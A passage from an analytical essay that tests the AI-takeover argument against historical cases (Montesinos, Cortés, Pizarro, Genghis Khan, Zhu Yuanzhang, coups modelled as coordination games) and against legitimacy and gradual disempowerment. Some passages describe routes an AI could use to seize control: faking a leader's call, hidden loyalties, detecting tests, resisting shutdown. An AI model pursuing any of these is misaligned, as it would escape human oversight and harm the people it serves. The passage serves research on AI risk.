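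*V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, but *V*(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the judges is worth nothing without also controlling the media, which is worth something on its own. The size of the bribes isn't enough to establish this. Legislators would have been cheap even if Congress had mattered a great deal, because so many were willing to take bribes. Television owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them, although McMillan and Zoido note that the channels were deep in debt.

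Montesinos escaped most of the limits that Reuter describes because he worked from inside the state. His intelligence service had a secret budget, and other ministries passed him cash. Prosecutors later estimated that the regime had embezzled over $600 million. He didn't need courts to enforce his deals, since his tapes could ruin anyone who betrayed him, including Fujimori. When Baruch Ivcher's television channel broadcast reports about torture and Montesinos's income, the government revoked Ivcher's citizenship, and a compliant judge gave control of the channel to more obedient shareholders. This caused protests in Lima and condemnation abroad, which helps explain why Montesinos usually preferred to pay channel owners.

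Montesinos also depended on President Fujimori, whom he had not put in power. Fujimori had won the 1990 election, and he became popular as inflation fell from over 7,000% a year to about 10% and police captured the leader of a brutal insurgency. Montesinos could use corruption to help keep Fujimori in office, but nothing suggests that he could have won public support himself.

One small cable channel, Channel N, never took Montesinos's money. Its owners also published Peru's most respected newspaper and may have valued their reputation too much to accept it. Montesinos may also have thought that a channel with only tens of thousands of viewers was harmless. In September 2000 an opposition politician obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The larger channels then broke their agreements with Montesinos and showed it too.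 Montesinos fled the country within weeks, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan in November.

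## Conquerors who started with few resources

Conquerors replace states, and a few of them started with only hundreds of men. Pablo Escobar, by contrast, could frighten the Colombian state but not replace it.

In the early 1500s, Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro defeated the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that these cases matter for AI. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, little knowledge of the place, and members who fight each other.

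Kokotajlo was responding to a simple model of takeover, which he describes in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that model, an AI that starts in a laboratory with very little money would need godlike technology, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks takeover is mostly diplomacy. People obey whichever contender they expect others to obey, and each victory brings in allies for the next fight. A force that doubled with every success would grow from 300 to over 75,000 after eight successes.

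Three great conquerors came from the same part of Europe within a generation, which suggests a shared cause rather than individual luck or talent. Kokotajlo proposes two causes, technology and cunning. He attributes the cunning to experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had already conquered islands and ports elsewhere.

### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519. *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Ross Hassig, 2016) puts his force at about 450 men. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had not authorized a conquest, so Cortés risked execution if he went home with nothing.

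Two interpreters let Cortés negotiate. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard, had learned Maya. Malinche, an enslaved woman whom a defeated Maya town gave to Cortés, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. She translated Nahuatl into Maya, which Aguilar then translated into Spanish. Through them Cortés learned that towns on the coast resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, and he made his first alliance there. History texts have only recently begun to count Malinche among the reasons for his success, according to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*.

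In August Cortés marched inland, and in September he met the army of Tlaxcala, a confederacy that the Aztecs had never conquered. After several battles, about 50 of his 300 Spaniards were dead and the food was nearly gone. HistoryNet estimates that his porters could have carried enough ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. The Tlaxcaltecs could have defeated him by surrounding his force and waiting.

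Tlaxcala offered Cortés an alliance because it had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and was losing. Armies in central Mexico won by breaking the enemy's line, which was hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish guns and crossbows could open gaps, and Tlaxcala had enough soldiers to attack through them. A rivalry between two of Tlaxcala's rulers also helped Cortés, because one of them stood to gain if the other's war against the Spaniards failed.

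The allies reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in November. It was an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, and its ruler, Moctezuma, let them in. On the traditional account, Cortés took him hostage within a week and governed through him for months. But as Kirkus Reviews points out, much of the story of Moctezuma's surrender comes from a letter by Cortés, who needed to impress the king of Spain. The historian Matthew Restall thinks Cortés did not control Moctezuma.

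In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Mexico with about 900 men and orders from Velázquez to arrest Cortés. Cortés took 266 men to the coast, defeated Narváez and took over his army. Hassig thinks he won mostly through bribery and treachery. Meanwhile the Spaniards left in Tenochtitlan massacred unarmed Aztecs at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés got back into the city but couldn't hold out. He fled on the night of 30 June and lost over 860 Spaniards. Moctezuma was dead by then, though accounts disagree about who killed him.

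Fewer than 500 Spaniards made it back to Tlaxcala, which sheltered them. Then smallpox, which had arrived with Narváez's expedition, spread through central Mexico. Hassig estimates that it killed about 40% of the population within a year, and the dead included Moctezuma's successor. Cortés and his allies returned at the end of December. A claimant to the throne of Texcoco, the empire's second city, joined them and gave them a base beside the lake, where they built 13 small warships. They began their assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, and the city surrendered on 13 August.

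| Stage | Spaniards | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|
| March inland, August 1519 | About 300 | 40–50 warriors and 200 porters |
| Arrival in Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | About 250 | A few thousand |
| Return to Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | About 1,300 | 2,000 newly recruited in Tlaxcala |
| Final assault, May 1521 | About 600 in three land armies | 60,000–75,000 |

Spaniards made up only about 1% of the land armies in the final assault. Hassig thinks indigenous leaders commanded the large forces, and he cites the timing of the campaigns as evidence. Mexican armies normally fought between December and early April, when farmers could leave their fields. On his own, Cortés had tended to attack outside that season, when his enemies were least ready. Once he depended on a huge allied army, he had to wait until it could assemble.

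### Pizarro and Afonso

Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the emperor a few years earlier, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed his mostly unarmed retinue and captured him. Atahualpa's armies held back because they feared he would be killed. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom, executed him anyway, and took the capital, Cuzco, with help from other Incas. Kokotajlo notes that the puppet ruler Pizarro installed, Manco Inca, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

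Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and secured Hormuz in 1515. His opponents had gunpowder, sometimes more of it than he did, and no epidemic weakened them.

Afonso's victories are good evidence that a small force can win without the help of disease. They are weaker evidence that it can take over an empire that way, because he wanted only ports, which Portuguese ships could supply and defend. Those ships were better than anything his enemies had in the region. He also had help from locals such as Timoji, a privateer who encouraged him to attack Goa. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year, and the Portuguese never managed to close the Red Sea to their competitors.

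### Who was using whom?

Restall objects mainly that the traditional story leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summarizes his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war among indigenous peoples. In a later book, according to HistoryNet, he calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky. Another HistoryNet article complains that scholars have long underrated Cortés as a general. His escape from Tenochtitlan and his return a few months later suggest unusual persistence, but he could return only because Tlaxcala, for its own reasons, had decided to keep him alive.

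If Tlaxcala was using Cortés, it is puzzling that Spain ended up ruling both Tlaxcala and the Aztecs. The archaeologist David Carballo offers part of an answer in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021). A victorious city in central Mexico normally left other cities' rulers, gods and economies alone, and just taxed them. The Tlaxcaltecs probably expected a new arrangement of this kind, with themselves near the top. Spain meant to rule directly. (Tlaxcala did win some autonomy, and kept it for the rest of the century.)

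The allies also had reason to see their neighbours as a greater threat than a thousand Spaniards. By the time the Spaniards had become the greater danger, the balance of power had shifted in their favour, because ships kept bringing more of them and new epidemics kept killing the indigenous population, including the Tlaxcaltecs. Zinoviev similarly judged Trotsky to be a greater threat than Stalin when he helped Stalin against him.

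Kokotajlo says the conquests succeeded more or less without support from home, though he grants that claiming to represent a great king may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get audiences. This understates what Spain contributed. HistoryNet's account of the Tlaxcaltec alliance estimates that later landings multiplied the number of Spaniards in Mexico perhaps eightfold, although about half of them died. Cortés had rebelled against a governor, but other Spaniards could join him because he still claimed to serve the king.

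The crown could also take back what it had granted. King Charles made Cortés governor in 1522, and a royal official suspended him in 1526. Portugal replaced Afonso with a rival in 1515, and he died within days of hearing about it. Pizarro kept his position longer, until fellow Spaniards murdered him in 1541. The lasting gains went to Spain and Portugal, so the three careers are better evidence that a state can expand with few resources than that a few men can win power for themselves.

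### Disease and cunning

Many readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that the conquerors succeeded mainly because of disease. He replied that Cortés got into Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, that the epidemic killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso had no help from disease. Even if disease had cut the strength of the two American empires by 90%, they would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may work only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading more history.

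Epidemics are an important caveat to the success of Cortés and Pizarro. Cortés's first stay in Tenochtitlan ended in a rout, and he won only after smallpox struck. Pizarro also arrived after an epidemic. The death toll understates the damage, because smallpox also killed rulers and left people unsure whom to obey. Some communities even asked Cortés to choose their new lords. Kokotajlo points out that civil wars and bad successions can cause similar confusion without disease, but a small force would still need that confusion.

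In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo tested his views by writing down what he expected to find before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the two conquests, then scoring himself. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. He ranked horses as the most useful technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns, though he thought the ships on the lake might belong higher. He marked his prediction about whether the Aztecs were worse at diplomacy than Cortés as "unclear".

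The evidence for superior cunning is better in Peru. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Atahualpa walked into an ambush that he might have avoided if he had heard what happened to Moctezuma. But Pizarro's advantage here was information, which a much less intelligent person could also have had. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might serve it as well as experience served the conquistadors. That is possible, but these cases can't confirm it.

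Prescott's account is also old. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* describes newer histories, many based on documents in indigenous languages, that reject technology or disease as a simple explanation for conquest.

To show that technology wasn't enough, Kokotajlo asks whether 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He doubts it, and infers that Cortés must have had better strategy and diplomacy. But the warriors could have been just as skilled at both and still failed, because they would also have lacked resistance to smallpox, any claim to speak for a distant king, and the standing of outsiders with no old feuds in the region.

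### How often expeditions failed

Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. But he had found Afonso by looking for another success, and selecting cases by their outcome can't reveal a failure rate.

Sixteen well-known Spanish attempts to conquer or settle parts of the American mainland between 1519 and the 1540s give a rough idea.

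| Result | Expeditions, with starting year |
|---|---|
| Took control (6) | Cortés in Mexico, 1519; Alvarado in Guatemala, 1524; Pizarro in Peru, 1531; Jiménez de Quesada in Colombia, 1536; Valdivia in central Chile, 1540; Montejo's family in Yucatán, 1540 |
| Failed (10) | Ponce de León in Florida, 1521; Pizarro on the way to Peru, 1524 and 1526; Ayllón on the coast north of Florida, 1526; Montejo in Yucatán, 1527 and 1531; Narváez in Florida, 1528; Almagro in Chile, 1535; de Soto in the American Southeast, 1539; Coronado in the American Southwest, 1540 |

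Six successes in 16 attempts is a surprisingly high rate for such small forces. The true rate was probably lower, since historians have written much less about small parties that vanished. The attempts also weren't independent, because Pizarro and the Montejos each succeeded only on their third try.

The target seems to have mattered more than the leader. Narváez, the man Cortés had beaten, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four members of the expedition reached Mexico, eight years later. Hernando de Soto is a better test of skill, because he had fought beside Pizarro in Peru and come home rich. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro had brought to meet Atahualpa. He took chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had taken Atahualpa, but each chief controlled only a small territory. After three years of fighting and wandering,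 he died near the Mississippi, and about half his men reached Mexico.

A small force had no central government to capture where there was no empire. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions notes that Spain did much worse against the Maya, whose many small states made them more resilient, and that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Kokotajlo replies that gaining control slowly can still count as conquest if the losers have already missed their last realistic chance to expel the invaders. This is a fair point about Mexico and Peru, but it doesn't apply where the invaders lost.

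### Temüjin and Zhu Yuanzhang

Temüjin, later known as Genghis Khan, started with few resources and no advantage in weapons. He fought his early wars against other people of the Mongolian steppe, who had the same horses and bows. Most of what historians know about his youth comes from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a chronicle written for his own family, so the details may be flattering.

Temüjin was about nine when his father, a minor chief, died and the family's followers abandoned them. He still had a noble name and his father's friendship with Toghrul, the ruler of the powerful Kereit people. With Toghrul's help he rescued his kidnapped wife and began to attract followers. Toghrul turned on him in 1203 and drove him off, leaving him with a few thousand men at most. Within months Temüjin surprised the Kereit in their camp, defeated them and absorbed their soldiers. By 1206 he ruled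 the whole Mongolian steppe.

Genghis Khan's way of organizing people helps explain why his army held together as it grew. Steppe leaders usually promoted relatives, but he gave commands to able outsiders, including Jebe, who had once shot his horse in battle. He divided his army into units of ten, a hundred and a thousand, often mixing men from different tribes so that they depended on him instead of their old chiefs. He also made his men finish a battle before they looted, and then shared out the plunder himself.

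Zhu Yuanzhang, a poor farmer's son, started with even less. He lost his parents and eldest brother in the famine and disease of 1344, and survived by joining a monastery and begging. China's Mongol rulers, the Yuan dynasty, were losing control because of floods, epidemics and their own quarrels. In 1352 Zhu joined a rebel band under Guo Zixing, who promoted him and let him marry his adopted daughter. After Guo died, Zhu took over much of his army and captured Nanjing in 1356.

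Zhu Yuanzhang punished looting, settled soldiers on farms to feed the army, and recruited scholars who could run a government. One of them advised him to build high walls, store grain and wait before claiming the throne. The advice worked partly because stronger rebels stood between him and the Yuan armies. He defeated Chen Youliang in a battle on Lake Poyang in 1363 and Zhang Shicheng in 1367, and founded the Ming dynasty in 1368.

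Two of Zhu Yuanzhang's rivals also rose from poverty as the Yuan dynasty fell. Chen Youliang was a fisherman's son, and Zhang Shicheng had smuggled salt. Somebody was likely to reunite China eventually. Zhu's victory is evidence that he was better or luckier than his rivals, but the collapse of the state gave a beggar the chance to become emperor.

### Skills, conditions and modern states

These conquerors were good at finding allies who needed them. Temüjin and Zhu also turned defeated enemies into soldiers, as Cortés did with Narváez's men. Cortés and Temüjin both kept a following together after a disaster. Book learning mattered much less. Pizarro was illiterate, and Temüjin probably was too. All of them could be brutal, but Temüjin and Zhu benefited from a reputation for rewarding followers and restraining troops. Similarly, in ordinary careers, being forceful seems to help and being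 ungenerous seems to hurt.

All of these conquerors faced divided societies. In Mexico, tributary peoples resented Aztec rule. The Incas had just fought a civil war, the steppe had no single ruler, and Yuan China was breaking up. Even Afonso played port rulers and their rivals against each other.

A modern Pizarro would face new obstacles. News of a kidnapped ruler would reach the next country within minutes. Many governments also have professional armies and civil servants who can keep working without their leader, so an invader would gain less by capturing that leader. Outside powers may intervene too. The French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the government of the Comoros, a small island state, with about 50 men in 1978. When he tried again in 1995, French troops landed and arrested him within about a week.

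A leader who starts with few resources can still take over a state that has already fractured. Ahmed al-Sharaa crossed from Iraq into Syria in 2011, as a civil war was starting, with a handful of men and money from al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. Over the next 13 years he broke with al-Qaeda, defeated or absorbed rival rebels, and built a government in one province. In late 2024 his coalition took Damascus in under two weeks. President Bashar al-Assad's soldiers mostly declined to fight, and the Russian, Iranian and Lebanese forces that had saved him before were busy with other wars.

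## Legitimacy, trust and accountability as sources of power

Assad still had tanks, aircraft and a large army on paper when his government fell, but too few people were willing to fight for him. Most political power likewise depends on others recognising a person's office, property or right to command, and it can vanish within days if they stop. An AI might be extremely clever and still have none of this power, because others have to grant it.

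### Why people obey

In the early twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber asked why people obey rulers who aren't standing over them with a weapon. Fear and self-interest explain some of it, but he thought stable rule also needs legitimacy, the shared belief that someone is entitled to obedience. He described three grounds for this belief:

- Tradition: people obey a king because their parents obeyed his father.
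- Charisma: followers think a leader has extraordinary gifts, as Asahara's disciples did.
- Law: people obey whoever holds an office under rules they accept, and only as far as those rules go.

In practice, rulers usually combine several sources of legitimacy. Khomeini had devoted personal followers and senior rank in an old religious hierarchy, and later held office under a new constitution.

Legal authority belongs to the office, so it can change hands immediately. An American president has the same abilities after his successor takes over at noon, but he can no longer command soldiers. This is what Patel means when he says that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate.

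Offices, titles and bank accounts give people power that takes little intelligence to use. A billionaire can move a fortune with a signature. People without that kind of authority have to get access another way, as hackers do. Computer security specialists call this privilege escalation, which means gaining access that nobody gave you. Intelligence helps a lot with that, and it also helps people gain authority and wealth honestly. But the institutions that control access can often take it away. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer, and the Russian state took Yukos from Khodorkovsky.

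The authority of an office is also harder to steal than a password. A hacker with access to a president's email could send orders to the army, but if an order were strange enough, officers would ask who had really sent it and what other officers were going to do about it.

### A game of expectations

Suppose a general tries to overthrow a president, and the one most soldiers obey will win. Each soldier gains 10 points for being on the winning side and loses 50 for being on the losing side, which may mean prison. Every soldier also slightly prefers the president, so staying loyal is worth an extra 2 points.

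| | Most others obey the president | Most others obey the general |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the president | 12 | −48 |
| Obey the general | −50 | 10 |

Each soldier does best by obeying whichever leader they expect the rest to obey, the president or the general, even though all of them would rather keep the president. Everyone obeying the president and everyone obeying the general are both stable outcomes, because no soldier gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

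A soldier who isn't sure what the others will do should switch once the general's chance of winning passes

½ + *b*/2*s*

Here *b* is the value of staying loyal (2 points) and *s* is the difference between being on the winning and the losing side (60 points). The soldier therefore switches at about 52%, and his own preference hardly affects his choice. If loyalty were worth 30 points, he would hold out until 75%, and if it were worth more than 60, he would never switch.

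In ordinary times, nobody has to work out whether soldiers will obey the president. They have obeyed so far, and everyone assumes they will continue to. A brilliant outsider lacks this advantage, because no soldier expects the others to take orders from a stranger.

### Evidence from coups

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups are coordination games. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with the views that coups are like battles, won by the stronger side, or like elections, won by the more popular side. Singh catalogued coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had been through several in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of these officers told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

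Plotters therefore try to seize the main radio station and announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has defected. A broadcast does this better than a private message to each officer because everyone knows that the others have heard it, which is also why a televised scandal threatened Montesinos.

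Expectations can also defeat the side with more force. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more troops than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

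About half of all coup attempts succeed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, along with 281 conspiracies. Governments can still be hard to overthrow, because plotters choose when to move, as Capozza (2026) points out in *When Coups Win*. If they all wait until they have an even chance, about half will succeed however secure most governments are. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, in over 12,000 country-years since 1950, so in a typical year a government had only about a 2% chance of losing power in a coup.

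*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded 76% of the time. Other officers succeeded 29% of the time, although many of them directly commanded fighting units. Singh's explanation is that senior officers can more easily make a coup's success look certain.

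Factors outside his theory could also explain the gap. A chief of staff can call on more troops than a captain can. And if Capozza is right that success rates depend on how good the odds must be before plotters will act, junior officers may succeed less often because they will accept worse odds.

Orbach objects that Singh gives too little weight to belief. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and support for it collapsed. In July 1944, German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assumed that their soldiers would not follow them while he was alive, and he survived their bomb. In the game's terms, many soldiers highly valued loyalty to the emperor or to Hitler, and every officer could use that loyalty to predict what the others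 were likely to do. Legitimacy can therefore protect a ruler even among people who don't believe in it.

If an AI announced that it was taking command, few soldiers would feel any duty to obey it, and even fewer would expect their colleagues to. It would have better prospects if its orders appeared to come from someone they recognised. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the plotters occupied a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public by phone and crowds came out to stop the tanks. An AI that could block or fake such a call might remove that defence.

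### Why it helps to be punishable

Granted power also depends on trust between individuals. People give someone control of a company's bank account only if they have some reason to think that person won't steal from it. The person may have good character, or may have a lot to lose by stealing.

Suppose a manager could steal $50,000 from a business's owner. The theft has a 60% chance of being discovered, which would cost the manager $200,000 in damages, lost salary and time in prison. The expected loss is $120,000, so even a selfish manager should stay honest. The owner can rely on this without knowing much about the manager's character. A manager with no savings, no career and no fear of prison can't offer the same assurance, however brilliant they are.

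In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that being open to lawsuits is a privilege for companies, because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Reuter's illegal bookmakers had this problem.

An AI acting on its own account would have much the same problem as the bookmakers.

| Sanction | Effect on a person | Effect on an AI |
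|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Loses money or property | None directly, since it has no legal property; its developer or user may have to pay |
| Prison | Loses years of life | None |
| Dismissal | Loses income and standing | Operators can shut it off, restrict it or retrain it |
| Disgrace | Loses friends and future partners | Customers may drop the model, which hurts its developer |

Dismissal is the sanction that transfers best to AI. It is stronger in one way, because a developer can also retrain an AI, while an employer cannot retrain a dishonest accountant's brain. But a punishment deters only those to whom it matters. Shutdown can therefore deter only a system that is motivated to keep running, and if that motive is strong, it also gives the system a reason to stop people from shutting it down.

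Testing can replace some of this, because a company can run a model through thousands of trial cases before trusting it with money, which it can't do with a job applicant. But a good record can mislead, as Madoff's excellent reputation did for decades. A model's record is less reassuring if the model can detect when it is being tested, or if the real job offers a much bigger reward for cheating than the trials did.

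Developers and users can also answer for what an AI does. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how AI may change free societies, proposes this for serious cases in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He thinks that when an AI's action could affect bystanders' safety or property, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible human or human-controlled organisation. If courts enforced such a rule, people could deal with an AI much as they deal with a company's junior employee, by trusting the employer.

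### Power without an office

An AI may not need recognised authority of its own if it can work through people who already have it. Rasputin and Montesinos both did this, but each depended on his patron. An AI adviser would also depend on its patron, as long as the patron could ignore it or switch to another system.

People may also hand authority to an AI because it does the job well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control this way without any AI plotting to take it. Companies that insist on close human oversight will be slower than competitors that let AI decide, and may go out of business. Laws on minimum wages, workplace safety and social security contributions also give employers a reason to prefer AI to human workers.

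Kulveit and colleagues' deeper worry is that institutions would have less reason to serve people if they no longer needed people's work. They think institutions behave fairly well partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because of that need. A state funded by taxes on its citizens has to keep them reasonably productive and willing to pay. One funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to care what citizens wanted, even if it still held elections.

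Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too mechanical. He argues that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that counteracts it, as if a society could slide into catastrophe without anyone organising against it. He expects serious conflict over AI, possibly well before the technology is capable of what people fear. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies which profit from AI will use their money to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder in every area at once.

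Jedlička seems right that people will resist. A survey cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) found that 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But Kulveit's argument is mainly about useful tools, and it is harder to give up a tool that competitors are using than to oppose a building.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with him, even though a government appeared to have given an AI one of its highest offices for the first time.

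Diella's practical role has also been smaller than its title suggests. In 2026 Rama was still announcing that the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a page by the government's Media and Information Agency, Diella is supposed to oversee technical specifications, price limits and bid evaluation, while decision-making "will remain human".

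This division of labour could still give Diella considerable influence. Stalin's Secretariat also began as an administrative office, and it became a source of power. Whoever writes a tender's specifications can often determine which company wins it, and a busy official may approve whatever Diella recommends.

So far, the people around Diella have attracted more suspicion than the software. The agency that created it came under investigation over rigged tenders, according to a headline in 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays work by an investigative journalism network. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. If that is right, Diella shows people using an AI's reputation for honesty, rather than an AI gaining power.

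### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should deliberately give AI authority. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, more people will die if we insist on a human driver. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

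Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Ball told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed the prospect.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he says that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their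 products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for cars and cancer drugs but much less so inside a government, because governing consists largely of tasks, such as choosing the best bid for a road or recommending someone for a job in the provinces. An AI that did thousands of these from start to finish would be governing to some extent, even if nobody had voted to let it.

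The executives publicly agree that humans should stay in charge, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that openly proposing AI rule is still unpopular. But they all sell systems that take over more and more decisions, and they can do so without calling it a handover.

### Can people take it back?

Giving people power is much less dangerous if those who gave it can take it back. At present they mostly can, because many people must still cooperate to carry out any large decision. Ball quotes David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, and worries that this may stop being true once machines can do the work of soldiers, police and officials.

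The coordination game shows how this could happen. Suppose 30% of the army consists of machines that always obey the general. The general then needs only 29% of the human soldiers, instead of half, for a majority. If machines make up more than half of the army, the general has a majority before any human has chosen a side. Every remaining soldier then does best by joining, so the game no longer has an outcome in which everyone stays loyal to the president.

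*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns mainly about human leaders, who have always needed other people's help to seize power and might be able to replace those people with AI. A head of state could deploy systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army later uses, or keep the most capable models for his own group. The report recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties.

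The same machines would be dangerous if they were really loyal to their own goals. Such an AI wouldn't need legitimacy in Weber's sense, because it wouldn't need humans to obey it.

Legitimacy is therefore a serious barrier to an AI that tries to seize control openly while people still run the army, the banks and the courts. It is a much weaker barrier to an AI that people find useful. Tradition and charisma may be hard for a machine to claim, but legal authority attaches to offices and procedures, and a parliament could already put an AI in charge of a procedure. If the AI then did the work well for twenty years, many people would probably come to see its decisions as legitimate. They could still withdraw its authority as long as humans controlled enough of the police and the army to enforce the withdrawal.

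## Whether human differences in intelligence are too small to judge AI by

Stalin, Cortés and Zhu Yuanzhang defeated other humans, and defenders of the takeover argument can say that even the cleverest and dullest humans are almost equally intelligent. If so, comparing them shows little about a mind far more intelligent than either. This reply applies to nearly all the evidence from human careers.

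### Yudkowsky's scale

The best-known version of this reply is a diagram in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He writes that in everyday life people picture a scale of intelligence running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein, in that order, near the left end of a line that continues far to the right.

Yudkowsky puts the village idiot next to Einstein on his diagram because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, and differ only by what he calls "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

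Yudkowsky also thinks a mind could be much smarter than Einstein, because evolution didn't shape human brains for science. People need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He suggests that humans evolved to hunt deer and then to argue for a larger share of the meat, and that the arguing probably took most of the brainpower. If so, people may be closer to the limit of what is possible in politics than in physics. It may then be harder for machines to outdo them in politics, which complicates the claim that intelligence brings power.

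### How widely people differ

*The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to found, argues that the human range is wide. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. People who do research or enter such contests are mostly above average, so the gap across the whole population is presumably wider.

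People who think the range is narrow often cite the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests. For his 1935 book, *The Range of Human Capacities*, he collected about ninety sets of measurements and compared the people who ranked 2nd and 999th in every 1,000. The table gives some of his ratios, as reported in William Stephenson's review of the book.

| Measurement | Ratio between the extremes |
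|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

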